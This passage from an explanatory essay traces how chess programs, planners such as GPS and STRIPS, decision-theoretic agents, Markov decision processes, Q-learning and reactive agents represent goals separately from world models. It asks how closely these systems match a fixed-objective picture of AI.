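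The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. The ratings are Elo ratings, on which a player who is 200 points ahead can expect to score about three points out of four. In a tournament between programs, on a different scale, they found:

| Program | Move probabilities only | Value estimates only | With search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
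| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | – | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16 | – | – | 2935 |

(Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero. The figure for Stockfish is with 1.5 seconds a move.)

Most of this skill remains without search, but search still adds several hundred rating points. The gap is larger in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which reports a network rated 1,658 when it plays its first choice and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The strongest engines all search. In April 2026, Stockfish was rated 3,652 and Leela 3,444, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026).

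The transformer also has the problem that Samuel solved by giving his program a sense of direction. When the transformer is winning easily, several moves get the highest possible score, so it chooses between them more or less at random and sometimes fails to win. The workaround was to let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions.

Ruoss and colleagues never trained their network to win. They trained it to predict Stockfish's numbers, and the goal comes in through the instruction to pick the move with the highest one. They also tried networks that simply predict Stockfish's move. Such a network has no score for anyone to reverse, so it is close to the impossible dictionary, squeezed into a form that fits on a computer. (There is some evidence that chess networks look ahead internally, which a dictionary doesn't do.)

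These networks seem to play at about master strength. Others use the word "grandmaster", but Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid it because online ratings run high and nobody has tested the networks in slow games. The strongest network they know of is a version of Chessformer, a transformer that treats each square of the board as a separate input. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, report that the design added more than 100 points to Leela, which then beat Stockfish in major tournaments while using search.

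Chessformer learned by imitating a search, which Miłosz and colleagues argue is a poor way to learn to play without one. They trained it further by having it play itself without search, rewarding wins and draws. It then solved 94.9% of a set of puzzles, up from 93.9%, and played as well as before or slightly better. They also trained a copy on puzzles alone, which improved most at puzzles but lost about 260 points of playing strength. Puzzle-solving usually goes along with good chess, but it was a bad objective to train on by itself.

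### How many of the five features does a chess program have?

Each of these designs has a single goal. Shannon's formula combines king safety, pawns and mobility into one number, and AlphaZero starts with only one number.

The goal is also fixed. Nothing that happens during a game changes the scoring of wins and losses, and even Samuel's program, which adjusted almost everything else, couldn't change how it scored the piece count.

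A chess program's goal is separate from its knowledge of the game if the program can search to the end. The separation weakens when the program has to stop earlier and score positions with an evaluation function. In AlphaZero, the rules are separate from the result of the game, but the network depends on both. A network that only predicts Stockfish's moves has no separate goal.

The goal determines most of a chess program's moves, but not all of them. Shannon suggested storing a few hundred standard openings for the machine to play from memory, and choosing at random between moves with nearly equal scores. Silver and colleagues describe Stockfish as having an opening book too, along with a table of the best moves for endings with very few pieces. A program plays a move from its opening book whether or not its search would have chosen it.

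Chess programs don't have open-ended goals. The state contains only the board and a few facts about the game, so no score can depend on the electricity supply or on whether somebody is about to switch the machine off. The chess machines that later appeared in arguments about AI risk need a much wider world model. The game also has to end, after at most 6,350 moves by Shannon's count. MuZero's search can continue past checkmate because it doesn't detect the end of a game, but its designers trained it to predict the same value for ever afterwards, so it gains nothing by continuing.

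## How did planning programs come to take the goal as an input?

A chess program usually needs a new evaluation function when its goal changes. Planning programs avoided this by reading in the goal along with a description of the task, so the user could change the goal without rewriting the program. An early example was the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began in 1957. They used it both to solve problems and to study how people solve them.

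### A core with no subject

One version of GPS ran on a computer with room for about 32,000 words, the units in which such machines stored data. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) lists 4,700 words for the general core, 2,100 for the material on symbolic logic, and 900 for the material on missionaries and cannibals, a river-crossing puzzle. The core dealt only with objects, such as a formula or an arrangement of people on two river banks, and operators, which turn one object into another, and it contained nothing about logic or the puzzle. To start a run, the user put the name of a subject in one memory cell and the name of a goal in another.

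GPS compared the object it had with the object it was meant to reach, picked a difference between them, and looked for an operator that reduces that sort of difference. This method is means-ends analysis. It used three types of goal:

- Transform object A into object B. GPS compares the two, sets up a goal of reducing the difference it finds, and then tries to transform the result into B.
- Reduce a difference between A and B. GPS looks the difference up in a table that lists the relevant operators, and sets up a goal of applying one of them.
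- Apply an operator to A. If A has the form the operator needs, GPS produces the new object. If it doesn't, GPS sets up a goal of reducing the difference between A and that form.

In Newell's simplest example, GPS has to turn the formula R·(−P ⊃ Q) into (Q ∨ P)·R. The dot means "and", ∨ means "or", ⊃ means "if … then" and the minus sign means "not", so the starting formula reads "R, and if not P then Q". It took ten goals:

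| Goal | What GPS did | Formula so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Transform | Found R on the wrong side | R·(−P ⊃ Q) |
| 2. Reduce | Looked up rules that change position | |
| 3. Apply | Used "A·B becomes B·A" | (−P ⊃ Q)·R |
| 4. Transform | Found ⊃ where the target has ∨ | |
| 5. Reduce | Looked up rules that change the connective | |
| 6. Apply | Used "A ⊃ B becomes −A ∨ B" | (P ∨ Q)·R |
| 7. Transform | Found P and Q in the wrong order | |
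| 8. Reduce | Looked up rules that change position | |
| 9. Apply | Used "A ∨ B becomes B ∨ A" | (Q ∨ P)·R |
| 10. Transform | Found no difference, and stopped | |

(In step 6, A is −P, and the two minus signs cancel.) At goal 5, GPS also checked that the new problem wasn't harder than the one it had started with. The logic material ranks differences by difficulty, and a wrong connective in one half of a formula counts as easier than having the two halves in the wrong order.

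GPS's ranking of differences and table of rules contained quite a lot of advice, but none of it was specific to the target (Q ∨ P)·R. The table listed ways to fix differences, whichever target they came from, whereas Shannon's 9 for a queen was tied to winning at chess. GPS could therefore take a new target in logic without any new advice.

Adding a new subject to GPS took a lot of work. Newell's list of what trigonometry would require includes new operators, new routines for reading and printing expressions, a new table and ranking, and a simplifying routine that had once taken about 200 instructions. He chose trigonometry because it was so similar to logic that it was almost guaranteed to be easy. He expected that making chess fit GPS at all would be a much more intricate problem.

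The river-crossing puzzle also raises the question of what belongs in the goal. Everybody has to cross in a small boat, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. GPS's goal was only that everybody should end up on the far side. The safety rule was a separate test in the description of the puzzle given to the program. In a version that imitated people moving physical pieces, the program made a crossing, checked it, and undid it if it broke the rule. The designer could treat the missionaries' safety as a limit on moves, though most people would probably call it part of the aim, and the program would still solve the puzzle.

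### A robot that pushes boxes

STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, applied means-ends analysis to a real robot. Fikes and Nilsson (1993), in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, describe the robot, Shakey, as a cart with a television camera. It moved between rooms and pushed large boxes.

A chess position fits on a grid, but a robot's surroundings include rooms, doors, boxes and much else. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, therefore described a state of the world as a list of statements in formal logic, such as ATR(a) for "the robot is at a" and AT(BOX1, c) for "box 1 is at c". The goal is a statement in the same language. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, an earlier technical note, wrote "push a box to place b" as

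∃u (BOX(u) ∧ AT(u, b))

or "there is something that is a box and is at b". This doesn't mention pushing, and any box will do.

Each operator has a precondition, which must be true before the robot can act, a delete list of statements that stop being true, and an add list of statements that become true. Two operators are enough here:

| Operator | Precondition | Delete list | Add list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
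| goto(m, n) | robot at m | robot at m | robot at n |
| push(k, m, n) | robot at m, object k at m | robot at m, k at m | robot at n, k at n |

Suppose the robot is at a, the only box is at c, and the goal is to have a box at b. STRIPS first tries to prove the goal from its list of statements. It fails because no statement puts a box at b, and the unfinished proof serves as the difference between the present state and the goal. STRIPS then looks for an operator whose add list would let the proof continue, and finds push(BOX1, m, b). The precondition of that operator, that the robot and the box both be at m, becomes a subgoal. The box is at c, so the robot has to get there, which goto(m, c) would achieve. That operator requires the robot to be at some starting point m, and the robot is already at a. STRIPS therefore applies goto(a, c) to its list, then push(BOX1, c, b). The goal now follows,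 so those two steps are the plan.

GPS needed a person to write down which operators could reduce which differences. STRIPS could work this out from its add lists, which record what each action makes true. These lists don't depend on the goal, so the same ones work for different goals.

Fikes and Nilsson tested the program on three tasks in a simulated layout of four rooms and a corridor. Pushing three boxes together took 66 seconds of computing and going to another room took 123. The third task was to turn on a light switch too high for the robot to reach, which took 113 seconds and produced an odd plan: go to a box, climb on it, climb off it, push it to the switch, climb on it again and turn on the light. The first climb is pointless, but the goal only asked for the light to be on. (The real robot couldn't climb boxes or turn on switches at all, so these operators made predictions that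 were false of it.)

In STRIPS, "world model" meant a list of statements describing the world in a single state. As Brachman and Levesque (2005) point out, that model does not include actions. Predictions require the operators, which turn one list into the next. So in the sense that applied to the delivery robot's map, STRIPS's world model is the operators together with the starting list, and the goal formula is still outside it.

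### What stays the same when the robot moves

Before STRIPS, the computer scientist Cordell Green had built a planner that worked entirely by proving theorems. It could prove that a robot that goes from a to c ends up at c, but this doesn't logically imply that a box at c is still there when the robot arrives. To prove that, Green's system needed an extra statement that if an object is at x and the robot goes from y to z, the object is still at x. It needed such a statement for each kind of fact that each action leaves unchanged, so ten actions and twenty kinds of fact could require nearly 200 statements. The system then had to use them to prove again after every move that the box was still in place.

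This is the frame problem, the difficulty of describing what an action changes without also listing everything it doesn't. Nilsson and Fikes avoided it by handling the effects of actions outside the logic. Each operator lists the statements it adds and deletes, and STRIPS carries over all the others unchanged, so the plan above doesn't have to prove that the walls stayed where they were.

The convention makes whoever writes the operators responsible for listing what each action changes. If a parcel is on box 1 and the delete list of push doesn't mention it, STRIPS will still list the parcel at c after the box has moved to b. Facts derived from other facts cause a similar problem. If the list says that two boxes are next to each other because of their positions, that statement must be removed when either box moves. STRIPS handled this by recording which basic facts each derived fact depended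 on.

Looking back in 1993, Fikes and Nilsson called their solution "vague and flawed" and said it was many years before anybody gave it a precise meaning. They still thought it was probably the main technical contribution of the work, and most research on automatic planning used the framework for years. The framework also assumed that only the robot's actions change the world, so Fikes and Nilsson needed a separate program to detect when events had departed from the plan.

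### Three blocks

Gerald Sussman, then a doctoral student under the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, found a small problem that can't be solved by achieving one part of the goal and then the next. In this problem, now called the Sussman anomaly, blocks A and B are on a table, and block C is on top of A. The goal is to have A on B and B on C, and the robot can move only one block at a time.

If the planner starts with "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B. Now it needs B on C, but B is underneath A, so it has to take A off again. If it starts with "B on C" instead, it can do that in one move, but then A is at the bottom of a pile of three, and it has to take B off C again to reach A.

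The shortest plan moves C to the table, B onto C, and then A onto B. The first and third moves serve "A on B" and the second serves "B on C", so a planner that finishes one part of the goal before starting the other can't find this plan. A planner that checks the whole goal again at the end can redo the part it undid, but if it starts with "A on B", it needs five moves.

STRIPS was exposed to this kind of trouble because it chose operators by their add lists and ignored what they deleted. Fikes and Nilsson note that an operator picked to complete a proof may delete a fact the proof relied on. A planner therefore has to treat "A on B and B on C" as one objective and consider both parts at every step. Two planners that each took one part and worked in turns would interfere with each other.

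### Two descriptions

By the late 1990s researchers had many planners but no common way to write problems for them. In 1998 Drew McDermott and colleagues designed the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), mainly so that planners could enter the same competition. In PDDL, a domain description gives the kinds of fact and the actions, with preconditions and effects much like those in STRIPS. A separate problem description lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal.

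In one well-known example, a robot with two grippers can move between rooms, pick up a ball and drop it. The domain description contains those three actions. The problem description lists two rooms and two balls, a starting state with everything in room A, and the goal that ball 1 is in room B. Replacing "ball 1" with "ball 2" in the goal gives the planner a new objective without changing the domain description.

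PDDL doesn't divide things exactly into a world model and an objective, since the starting state is in the same description as the goal. Its line runs between what a whole family of problems has in common and what differs from one to the next, much as GPS kept its logic material apart from any particular formula. Still, the goal has a labelled place of its own, and the planner is a third thing, which someone else may have written without knowing about balls or rooms. (Later versions also let a problem grade plans, for instance by the fuel they use.)

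### A test and a generator

Long before PDDL, Newell and Simon had turned this arrangement into an account of what a problem is. In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, published in 1976, they argued that stating a problem means supplying a test for solutions and a generator of candidates, and that solving it means generating a candidate that passes the test. In Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks how anyone can look for what they don't know, or recognise it when they find it. Newell and Simon offered their account as an answer, since a test lets you recognise a solution you have never seen.

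Separating the test for a solution from the generator of possible solutions explains how a problem can be easy to state and hard to solve. Chess has a simple test, checkmate, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves. Newell and Simon wrote that we measure a system's intelligence by its ability to achieve stated ends in the face of difficulties. Under this measure, somebody has already stated the ends, which is close to how the fixed-objective picture separates the goal from the ability to reach it.

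But Newell and Simon's own example shows that a good problem solver doesn't keep the test and the generator entirely separate. Take the equation 2X + 1 = 5X + 7. A poor generator would try one number after another. A better one subtracts 5X from both sides, then subtracts 1, then divides by −3, and gets X = −2 without a wrong guess, because every step it can take leaves the solution unchanged. Newell and Simon describe this as building into the generator some of the tests that the solution must pass.

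That makes it efficient but less general. If the question changes to when 2X + 1 is *greater than* 5X + 7, the same three steps give X > −2, which is wrong (X = 0 would require 1 > 7). The right answer is X < −2, because dividing by a negative number reverses an inequality. Only the test has changed, but a generator built for the old test no longer works. Goals in STRIPS were easy to swap partly because the program had very little knowledge of this kind built in, so it had to search instead.

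### When nobody supplies the test

All of this assumes that there is a test for whether the goal has been reached. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) lists what GPS needs before it can begin, starting with a description of the solution or a test for it, and asks how many real problems come with one. His main example is an architect designing a house. The client mentions a family size and a budget, which leave most of the goal open, so the architect starts without a definite test for whether a proposed house is right.

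The test a design must pass takes shape during the work. Thinking about heating reminds the architect that the house should stay at 70 degrees Fahrenheit in the coldest weather likely there, which affects the walls. An architect who designs the front before the floor plan will end up with a different kind of house from one who starts with the floor plan. The design may later stop meeting some of its earlier requirements without anybody noticing. Simon found much the same pattern in an old account of how the British navy designed battleships. The admirals set out the speed and armour in general terms, then some fourteen departments added requirements and compromised when these clashed.

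Simon concluded that it was hardly an exaggeration to say there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that somebody has prepared for a problem solver. On this account, planning programs had clearly defined goals partly because people had prepared them. Critics had gone further and claimed that the preparation was the real problem solving. Simon replied that, if so, a person would find only the first problem of a given type hard, since the preparation would then be done.

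He also didn't think ill-structured problems needed new methods. A GPS could work on one well-defined piece at a time, while a second process searched a large memory and brought in new constraints and subgoals as they became relevant. This may well describe how architects work, but it gives up one of the five features, because the system's goals now change as it works. Nothing in the system contains the objective of a good house for this client in a form that could be tested, even if one could say that this was the real objective all along and the architect was only finding out what it involved.

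### A goal that gets finished

Among programs that start with a test, a planner's goal is easier to remove and replace than anything in a chess program that can't search to the end of the game. A planner also has a single goal, even when that goal has several parts, and nothing the planner works out changes it. GPS constantly created and completed subgoals, but its top-level goal stayed the same until the run ended.

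The goal controls most of what the planner does, but not all of it. Whatever its goal, GPS also stopped when it had run for too long or its tree of goals had become too deep, like the delivery robot with its bumper switch. And a goal formula tests only the final state, so it doesn't restrict how the robot gets there, as the extra climb on the way to the light switch shows.

Planners differ most from the fixed-objective picture in that their task can be finished. If a box is already at b when the run starts, STRIPS proves the goal from its initial list of facts and the plan is empty. Otherwise, the robot fetches a box and is done. The goal formula gives it no reason to fetch a second box or guard the first, because every state with a box at b satisfies the formula equally well. Goals that can be met to different degrees can remove this stopping point.

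## What changes when a planner maximises expected utility instead of reaching a goal?

Someone who gives STRIPS the goal of getting a box to location b can't add that a short route is better than a long one, or a reliable plan better than a risky one. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, list other everyday instructions that a goal condition can't express, such as finishing by noon, though slightly late will do, and fetching three library books, or two if somebody has borrowed the third. Most planning researchers accepted this limitation. Haddawy and Hanks examined 67 conference papers from the 1990s that described a planning program, and in 55 of them a plan succeeded simply if the goal held at the end.

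A utility function can express all these instructions, because it gives each outcome a number instead of a pass or a fail.

### The price of bananas

*Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II* (Feldman and Sproull, 1977) applies expected utility to a standard planning puzzle. Bananas hang from the ceiling, out of a monkey's reach, and there are boxes it can push and climb. A planner like STRIPS soon finds a plan: walk to a box, push it under the bananas, climb up and eat. The plan works with any box, so the planner has no reason to choose one over another.

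Feldman and Sproull gave eating a utility of 200 and gave every step a cost. For box B, the walk costs 13, the push 36, the climb 20 and the eating 5. They also made some of the boxes cardboard, which collapses under the monkey. If a box has a probability of 0.8 of being wooden, the expected utility of using box B is

0.8 × (200 − 13 − 36 − 20 − 5) + 0.2 × (−13 − 36 − 20) = 87

The program could then look for changes to the plan that raise this number:

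| Plan | Expected utility |
| --- | --- |
| Use box B | 87 |
| Walk to box B and thump it first (costs 10, always right) | 88 |
| Look at box B from a distance first (costs 20, wrong one time in ten) | 69 |
| Use box B, and try box C if it collapses | 96 |

If the monkey thumps the box first, it avoids a wasted push and climb in the one case in five where the box is cardboard. The push and climb together reduce utility by 56, so avoiding them is worth 0.2 × 56 = 11.2 on average, slightly more than the 10 lost by thumping. Decision theorists call the 11.2 the value of information, and the program adds a test to the plan whenever the test's value of information is greater than the utility lost by doing it.

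Feldman and Sproull treated planning the same way. More planning can't add more than the gap between a plan's expected utility and the most it could achieve, so the program should act once planning would use up more utility than that gap. They called this rule ad hoc because it uses the most that planning could add instead of the amount it probably would.

### Goals as shorthand

If a planner chooses actions by their expected utility, it isn't obvious what a goal is for. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, argue that a goal is a rough summary of preferences. A monkey may get bananas but slip on a peel, so some outcomes with bananas are worse than some without. On their account, having bananas is still a goal if the monkey prefers having them when everything else is equal.

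Even this depends on what counts as "everything else". Someone may prefer to wear a raincoat in the rain and prefer not to otherwise. Wearing a raincoat is then not a goal in general, though staying dry might be.

Haddawy and Hanks proved that choosing the plan most likely to reach a goal is the same as maximising expected utility if and only if the utility function has just two values, a high one for every outcome where the goal holds at the end and a low one for all the others. They still thought goals were useful to a planner. Unlike a general utility function, a goal formula shows which actions are relevant, as the add lists did in STRIPS, and sets a time after which there is nothing left to plan.

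### A parcel that has probably arrived

Suppose the delivery robot has left a parcel in room 214 and is 99% sure it was the right room. A planner with a goal condition either has the statement "the parcel is in room 214" on its list or doesn't. If 99% is enough to put it on the list, the planner counts the goal as reached and the robot stops.

A robot that maximises expected utility compares stopping with going back to check. Say that a check, with a correction if the parcel turns out to be in the wrong place, would raise the probability to 99.9%. If the parcel's arrival is worth v, the check is worth

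0.999v − 0.99v = 0.009v

The robot therefore checks again unless the check costs more than 0.9% of the parcel's value, or 90 cents for a $100 parcel.

A second check that raised the probability to 99.99% would be worth 9 cents, and a third would be worth less than 1 cent. If each check costs 5 cents, the robot checks twice and stops. If checks cost nothing, it never stops, because there is always some doubt left to remove. The robot only takes a cost into account if it is in the utility function. If the designer leaves out the electricity and the interruptions to people, the robot treats checking as free.

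Going back to a pass-or-fail goal doesn't solve this. A robot that maximises the *probability* of reaching such a goal has Haddawy and Hanks's two-valued utility function, which depends only on whether the goal is reached, so every check that helps is worth making. A threshold does stop the robot, because one that needs only a 95% chance of success has already finished. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) mentions this as another way to judge a plan, by asking whether it reaches the goal with sufficient probability while almost certainly avoiding disasters.

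### Markov decision processes

The monkey's problem ends when it eats, but many problems never end. The mathematician Richard Bellman gave an example in *A Markovian Decision Process* (1957). A factory machine wears out as it runs, and at each stage the owner can keep running it, inspect it for hidden faults or replace parts. Every choice has a cost and changes the chances of a breakdown later.

Bellman's model became the standard one for decisions made in sequence. In the form that Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) give in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, a Markov decision process has four parts:

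- a set of states, such as how long ago someone last inspected each part of the machine;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.

"Markov" means that the present state contains everything in the past that helps to predict what comes next. The agent tries to maximise its total reward. If the process goes on for ever, the total could be infinite, so each step's reward is usually weighted by γ times the weight of the step before, where γ is slightly less than 1. The expected total is then the same as if every reward counted in full but the process had a probability of 1 − γ of ending after each step.

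Let V\*(s) be the most total reward the agent can expect from state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V\*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s, a, s′) V\*(s′) ]

The sum covers every possible next state s′. The equation means that a state's value is the reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of the states that action can lead to. Once V\* is known, the agent needs to look only one step ahead, because V\* already accounts for everything after that.

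Ronald Howard proved that some fixed rule, with one action for each state, is best from every starting point. His 1960 book describes a taxi driver who works in three towns. In each town the driver can cruise for passengers or wait at a cab stand, and in two of them the driver can also wait for a radio call. The driver earns the highest average profit by going to the cab stand in every town. The problem has no goal state and no end point.

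Planning researchers came to use this model too. Boutilier and colleagues describe an office robot that fetches coffee, delivers mail and tidies a laboratory. Its moves fail one time in ten, and new mail arrives and the laboratory gets untidy again whatever the robot does. They treat older planning problems as a special case in which actions always work, the agent knows the state and only the goal matters.

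### Is there a best plan?

The philosopher John Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that an agent in the real world shouldn't look for the best plan, because there usually isn't one. Suppose an office robot has to take a document to either office 1 or office 2, and office 1 is easier to reach. "Go to office 1" is the better plan. But "go to office 2, then recharge the battery" may have a higher expected utility, since a charged battery is useful, and "go to office 1, then recharge" is better still. An agent can nearly always add another useful errand to its plan, so if it may adopt only a plan that no other plan beats, it usually can't adopt any.

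This argument would not apply to a plan for the agent's whole future, since nothing could be added to it. The best policy for a Markov decision process covering the whole world would be such a plan, but Pollock replies that no agent could find it. An agent that keeps track of just 300 yes-or-no facts can be in 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than his figure of 10⁷⁸ for the number of elementary particles in the universe. He suggests that the agent combine all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out into one "master plan", and judge a new plan by whether it improves the master plan.

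Pollock's argument about what an agent can search for is strong, but it keeps maximising expected utility as the standard for comparing master plans. He also accepts that the ordinary approach may work for something as limited as a mail robot.

### States the agent can't see

So far the agent has always known which state it is in. If it doesn't, it can keep a belief state, a probability for every state it might be in. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a row of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look alike. The robot is equally likely to start in any of those three. When it tries to move east, it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise moves west. It tries once and doesn't see the goal, so the probabilities for squares 1, 2 and 4 are now 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. After it tries again and still doesn't see the goal, they are about 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74,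 so the robot is probably at the east end.

An agent like this has a state estimator, which updates the belief state after each action and observation, and a policy, which turns the belief state into an action. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) describes the same division in control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines. The estimator uses the transition probabilities and the reliability of the sensors but not the rewards, so two robots with different objectives would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence.

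The policy, though, generally has to use the whole belief state and not just a best guess. Control engineers have a theorem that says when a best guess is enough. Suppose a boat is x metres off course, and turning the rudder by u moves it bu metres. The captain wants the boat close to its course but would rather not steer hard, so the cost is (x + bu)² + ru², where r is how much hard steering matters. The captain doesn't know x, only an estimate x̂ with a variance (average squared error) of σ². The expected cost is

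(x̂ + bu)² + σ² + ru²

Steering has no effect on σ², so the captain's best choice is u = −b/(b² + r) × x̂, the same as if the estimate were exactly right.

The full theorem, the separation principle, covers steering over a period of time. It requires the state to change linearly, as the boat's position does, costs to be quadratic (made up of squares), and noise to be Gaussian, which means that it follows a bell curve. The best control is then

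u(t) = K(t) x̂(t)

where the estimate x̂(t) comes from a Kalman filter, a formula that corrects the model's prediction with each new sensor reading. As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains, an engineer can work out K as if the state were known, design the filter from the sensor and noise models, and then put the two together. A new cost means a new K and the same filter.

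Proving this over time is harder than the boat example suggests, because today's steering might affect how much the captain learns tomorrow. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, point out that early proofs often assumed it doesn't. They prove the result for controllers whose feedback loop has exactly one solution for every course of the noise. Their proof also covers some non-Gaussian noise, including noise with sudden jumps.

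In this setting the separation between estimates and objective is a theorem. The world model and the objective are not fully separate, though, because the boat's K is −b/(b² + r), which combines b, a fact about the boat, with r, a fact about what the captain wants. Someone who knew only that K was −0.5 couldn't work out b or r.

The best guess is no longer enough if the cost function isn't quadratic. Suppose a reef ten metres to the left of the course would sink the boat. The captain should then keep further to the right when the estimate is less certain, so the best steering depends on σ². The best guess is also not enough when actions bring information. In a problem from Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a large reward is behind the other. The agent can listen for a small penalty, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time.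 A method that assumes all doubt will disappear after the next step never listens, because it expects to find out anyway.

Uncertainty also connects the two parts of the agent in practice, because the objective determines what evidence the estimator receives, even though the estimator's formula doesn't include the objective. A robot rewarded for parcels will look at parcels and may never learn much about anything else.

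### Learning without a world model

An agent that predicts the results of its actions with transition probabilities is model-based. A model-free agent skips the prediction and learns a score for each action directly. Q-learning, which the computer scientist Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table with a score Q(s, a) for every action in every state. The score estimates the total reward from taking action a and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the agent takes action a, gets reward r and lands in state s′, it adjusts the score:

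new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a) ]

Here α sets how far the score moves, and the maximum is the best score available in s′. The textbook chapter *Dynamic Programming* describes how to turn Bellman equations into update rules for improving estimates. Q-learning does this with single experiences instead of summing over every possible next state.

Suppose a robot in a lobby can deliver a parcel to a desk at the end of either the left or the right corridor. The reward is 10 at the left desk and 4 at the right. After enough practice, a Q-learner has a score of 10 for going left and 4 for going right (with γ = 1). A model-based planner has a map of the corridors and a reward function that includes both rewards. Both robots go left every time.

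Now the left desk stops paying. Somebody changes the 10 in the planner's reward function to 0, and on its next trip the planner goes right. The Q-learner has no such number to change. It has to find out by going left, and with α = 0.5 this is what happens:

| Trip | Score for going left | Score for handing over at the left desk | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Left |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | Left |
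| 3 | 7.5 | 2.5 | Left |
| 4 | 5 | 1.25 | Left |
| 5 | 3.125 | 0.625 | Right |

The Q-learner makes four wasted trips. The bad news reaches the desk's score first and the lobby's score only on later trips. If nobody had told the planner either, it would have made one wasted trip, recorded the new payment and worked out the rest. If instead the right desk had started paying 20, the Q-learner might never have noticed, since it had stopped going there. (For this reason, Q-learners usually try a random action now and then.)

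A Q-learner's score combines its objective with its predictions. The score of 10 for going left could come from a reward of 10 that always arrives or a reward of 20 that arrives half the time, and the table doesn't record which. The umbrella example had the same problem, but here the objective and the predictions were never separate inside the agent.

The two robots behaved identically until the reward changed, so changing the reward is a useful way to tell the two kinds of agent apart. But a Q-learner can also switch routes as soon as the address on the parcel changes, if its state includes the address and it has practised with every one, because it has separate scores for each address. A test of whether an agent plans therefore has to use an objective the agent hasn't practised.

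### A job with no end

All these agents have a single objective, so the reward function must specify how much mess in the laboratory is acceptable to get the coffee there sooner.

The reward function also stays the same when the robot switches tasks. The office robot goes for coffee when somebody asks, then goes back to tidying. Boutilier and colleagues make "there is an unfilled request for coffee" part of the state, so a request changes the state and not the reward function. Designers can handle any change of aim they foresee in this way. Pollock thinks a planetary rover would need to adopt new goals as it operates. If its goal were never to be caught in the open in a sandstorm, being caught once would make the goal permanently unattainable, and the rover would have no reason to shelter from the next storm. This problem comes from using pass-or-fail goals, and a penalty for each storm would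 solve it.

In a planner, the reward function controls every action, since the best policy specifies an action for every state. Feldman and Sproull extended this control to decisions about looking and thinking. In a Q-learner, the reward affects actions only through learning. A robot that has learned to go left will keep going left if someone switches off both the rewards and the updates to its Q-table.

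An objective can go on indefinitely and still cover only a small part of the world. The office robot's work never finishes, because the laboratory always gets untidy again. But its world model has only 400 states (five locations, five levels of tidiness and four yes-or-no facts about mail and coffee), so its rewards can't depend on anything outside the office.

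## Did belief-desire-intention agents have fixed goals?

The office robot that fetches coffee can follow a policy worked out in advance for all 400 of its states. Most agents have far too many states for that, so they must plan as they go, while the world changes around them. Suppose the delivery robot needs 2 seconds to plan a route, and something in the building changes every 4 seconds, such as a door opening or somebody moving a trolley. If the robot replans after every change, it spends half its time planning, and nearly all the new routes are the same as the old ones. If something changes every 2 seconds, it spends all its time planning and never moves. A robot that never replans avoids this problem, but it gets stuck for good when it meets a blocked corridor.

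In their 1995 paper *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff point out that the usual approaches lead to reconsidering choices either too often or too rarely. Under decision theory, an agent chooses again whenever its situation changes, while an ordinary computer program runs to the end even if its task is no longer worth doing. In the 1980s, some researchers responded to this problem by giving up on plans, and others looked for a sensible rule about when to reconsider them.

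### Doing without a plan

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots out of layers of simple behaviours that all ran at once. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, and a higher one made it wander about. Critics often thought he opposed any internal model of the world. *Intelligence without Representation*, a history that shares its title with one of his papers, quotes his reply. He allowed "partial models of the world", but wrote, "I reject explicit representations of goals within the machine."

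*Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) described a program that played the video game Pengo, in which a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. A kicked cube slides in a straight line until it hits something. In one situation, no cube is in line with the bee, but the penguin can kick a cube to the right so that it stops against another cube, in line with the bee, and then kick it at the bee. A planning program might plan this as four steps, and would then have to keep checking that all four still made sense. Pengi had no plan and decided afresh what to do at every moment, but it could still take into account what would happen if it kicked a cube.

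Pengi also identified things by their part in what it was doing, rather than keeping a list of individual bees such as BEE-34 and BEE-35. A label such as "the bee I am chasing" could apply to different bees at different times. This makes it hard to separate Pengi's objective from its picture of the world. To make the penguin protect bees, someone would need to change what it looked for as well as what it did.

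In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) accept that people use plans, but deny that a plan controls its user as a program controls a computer. They think a plan is more like directions from a friend. The person following them has to work out which turning the friend meant, and can take a short cut. Many researchers were unconvinced. Matthew Ginsberg criticised "universal plans", which specify a reaction to every possible situation, and extended the criticism to Pengi. Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, still holding that activity doesn't require plans.

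### Why people settle on intentions

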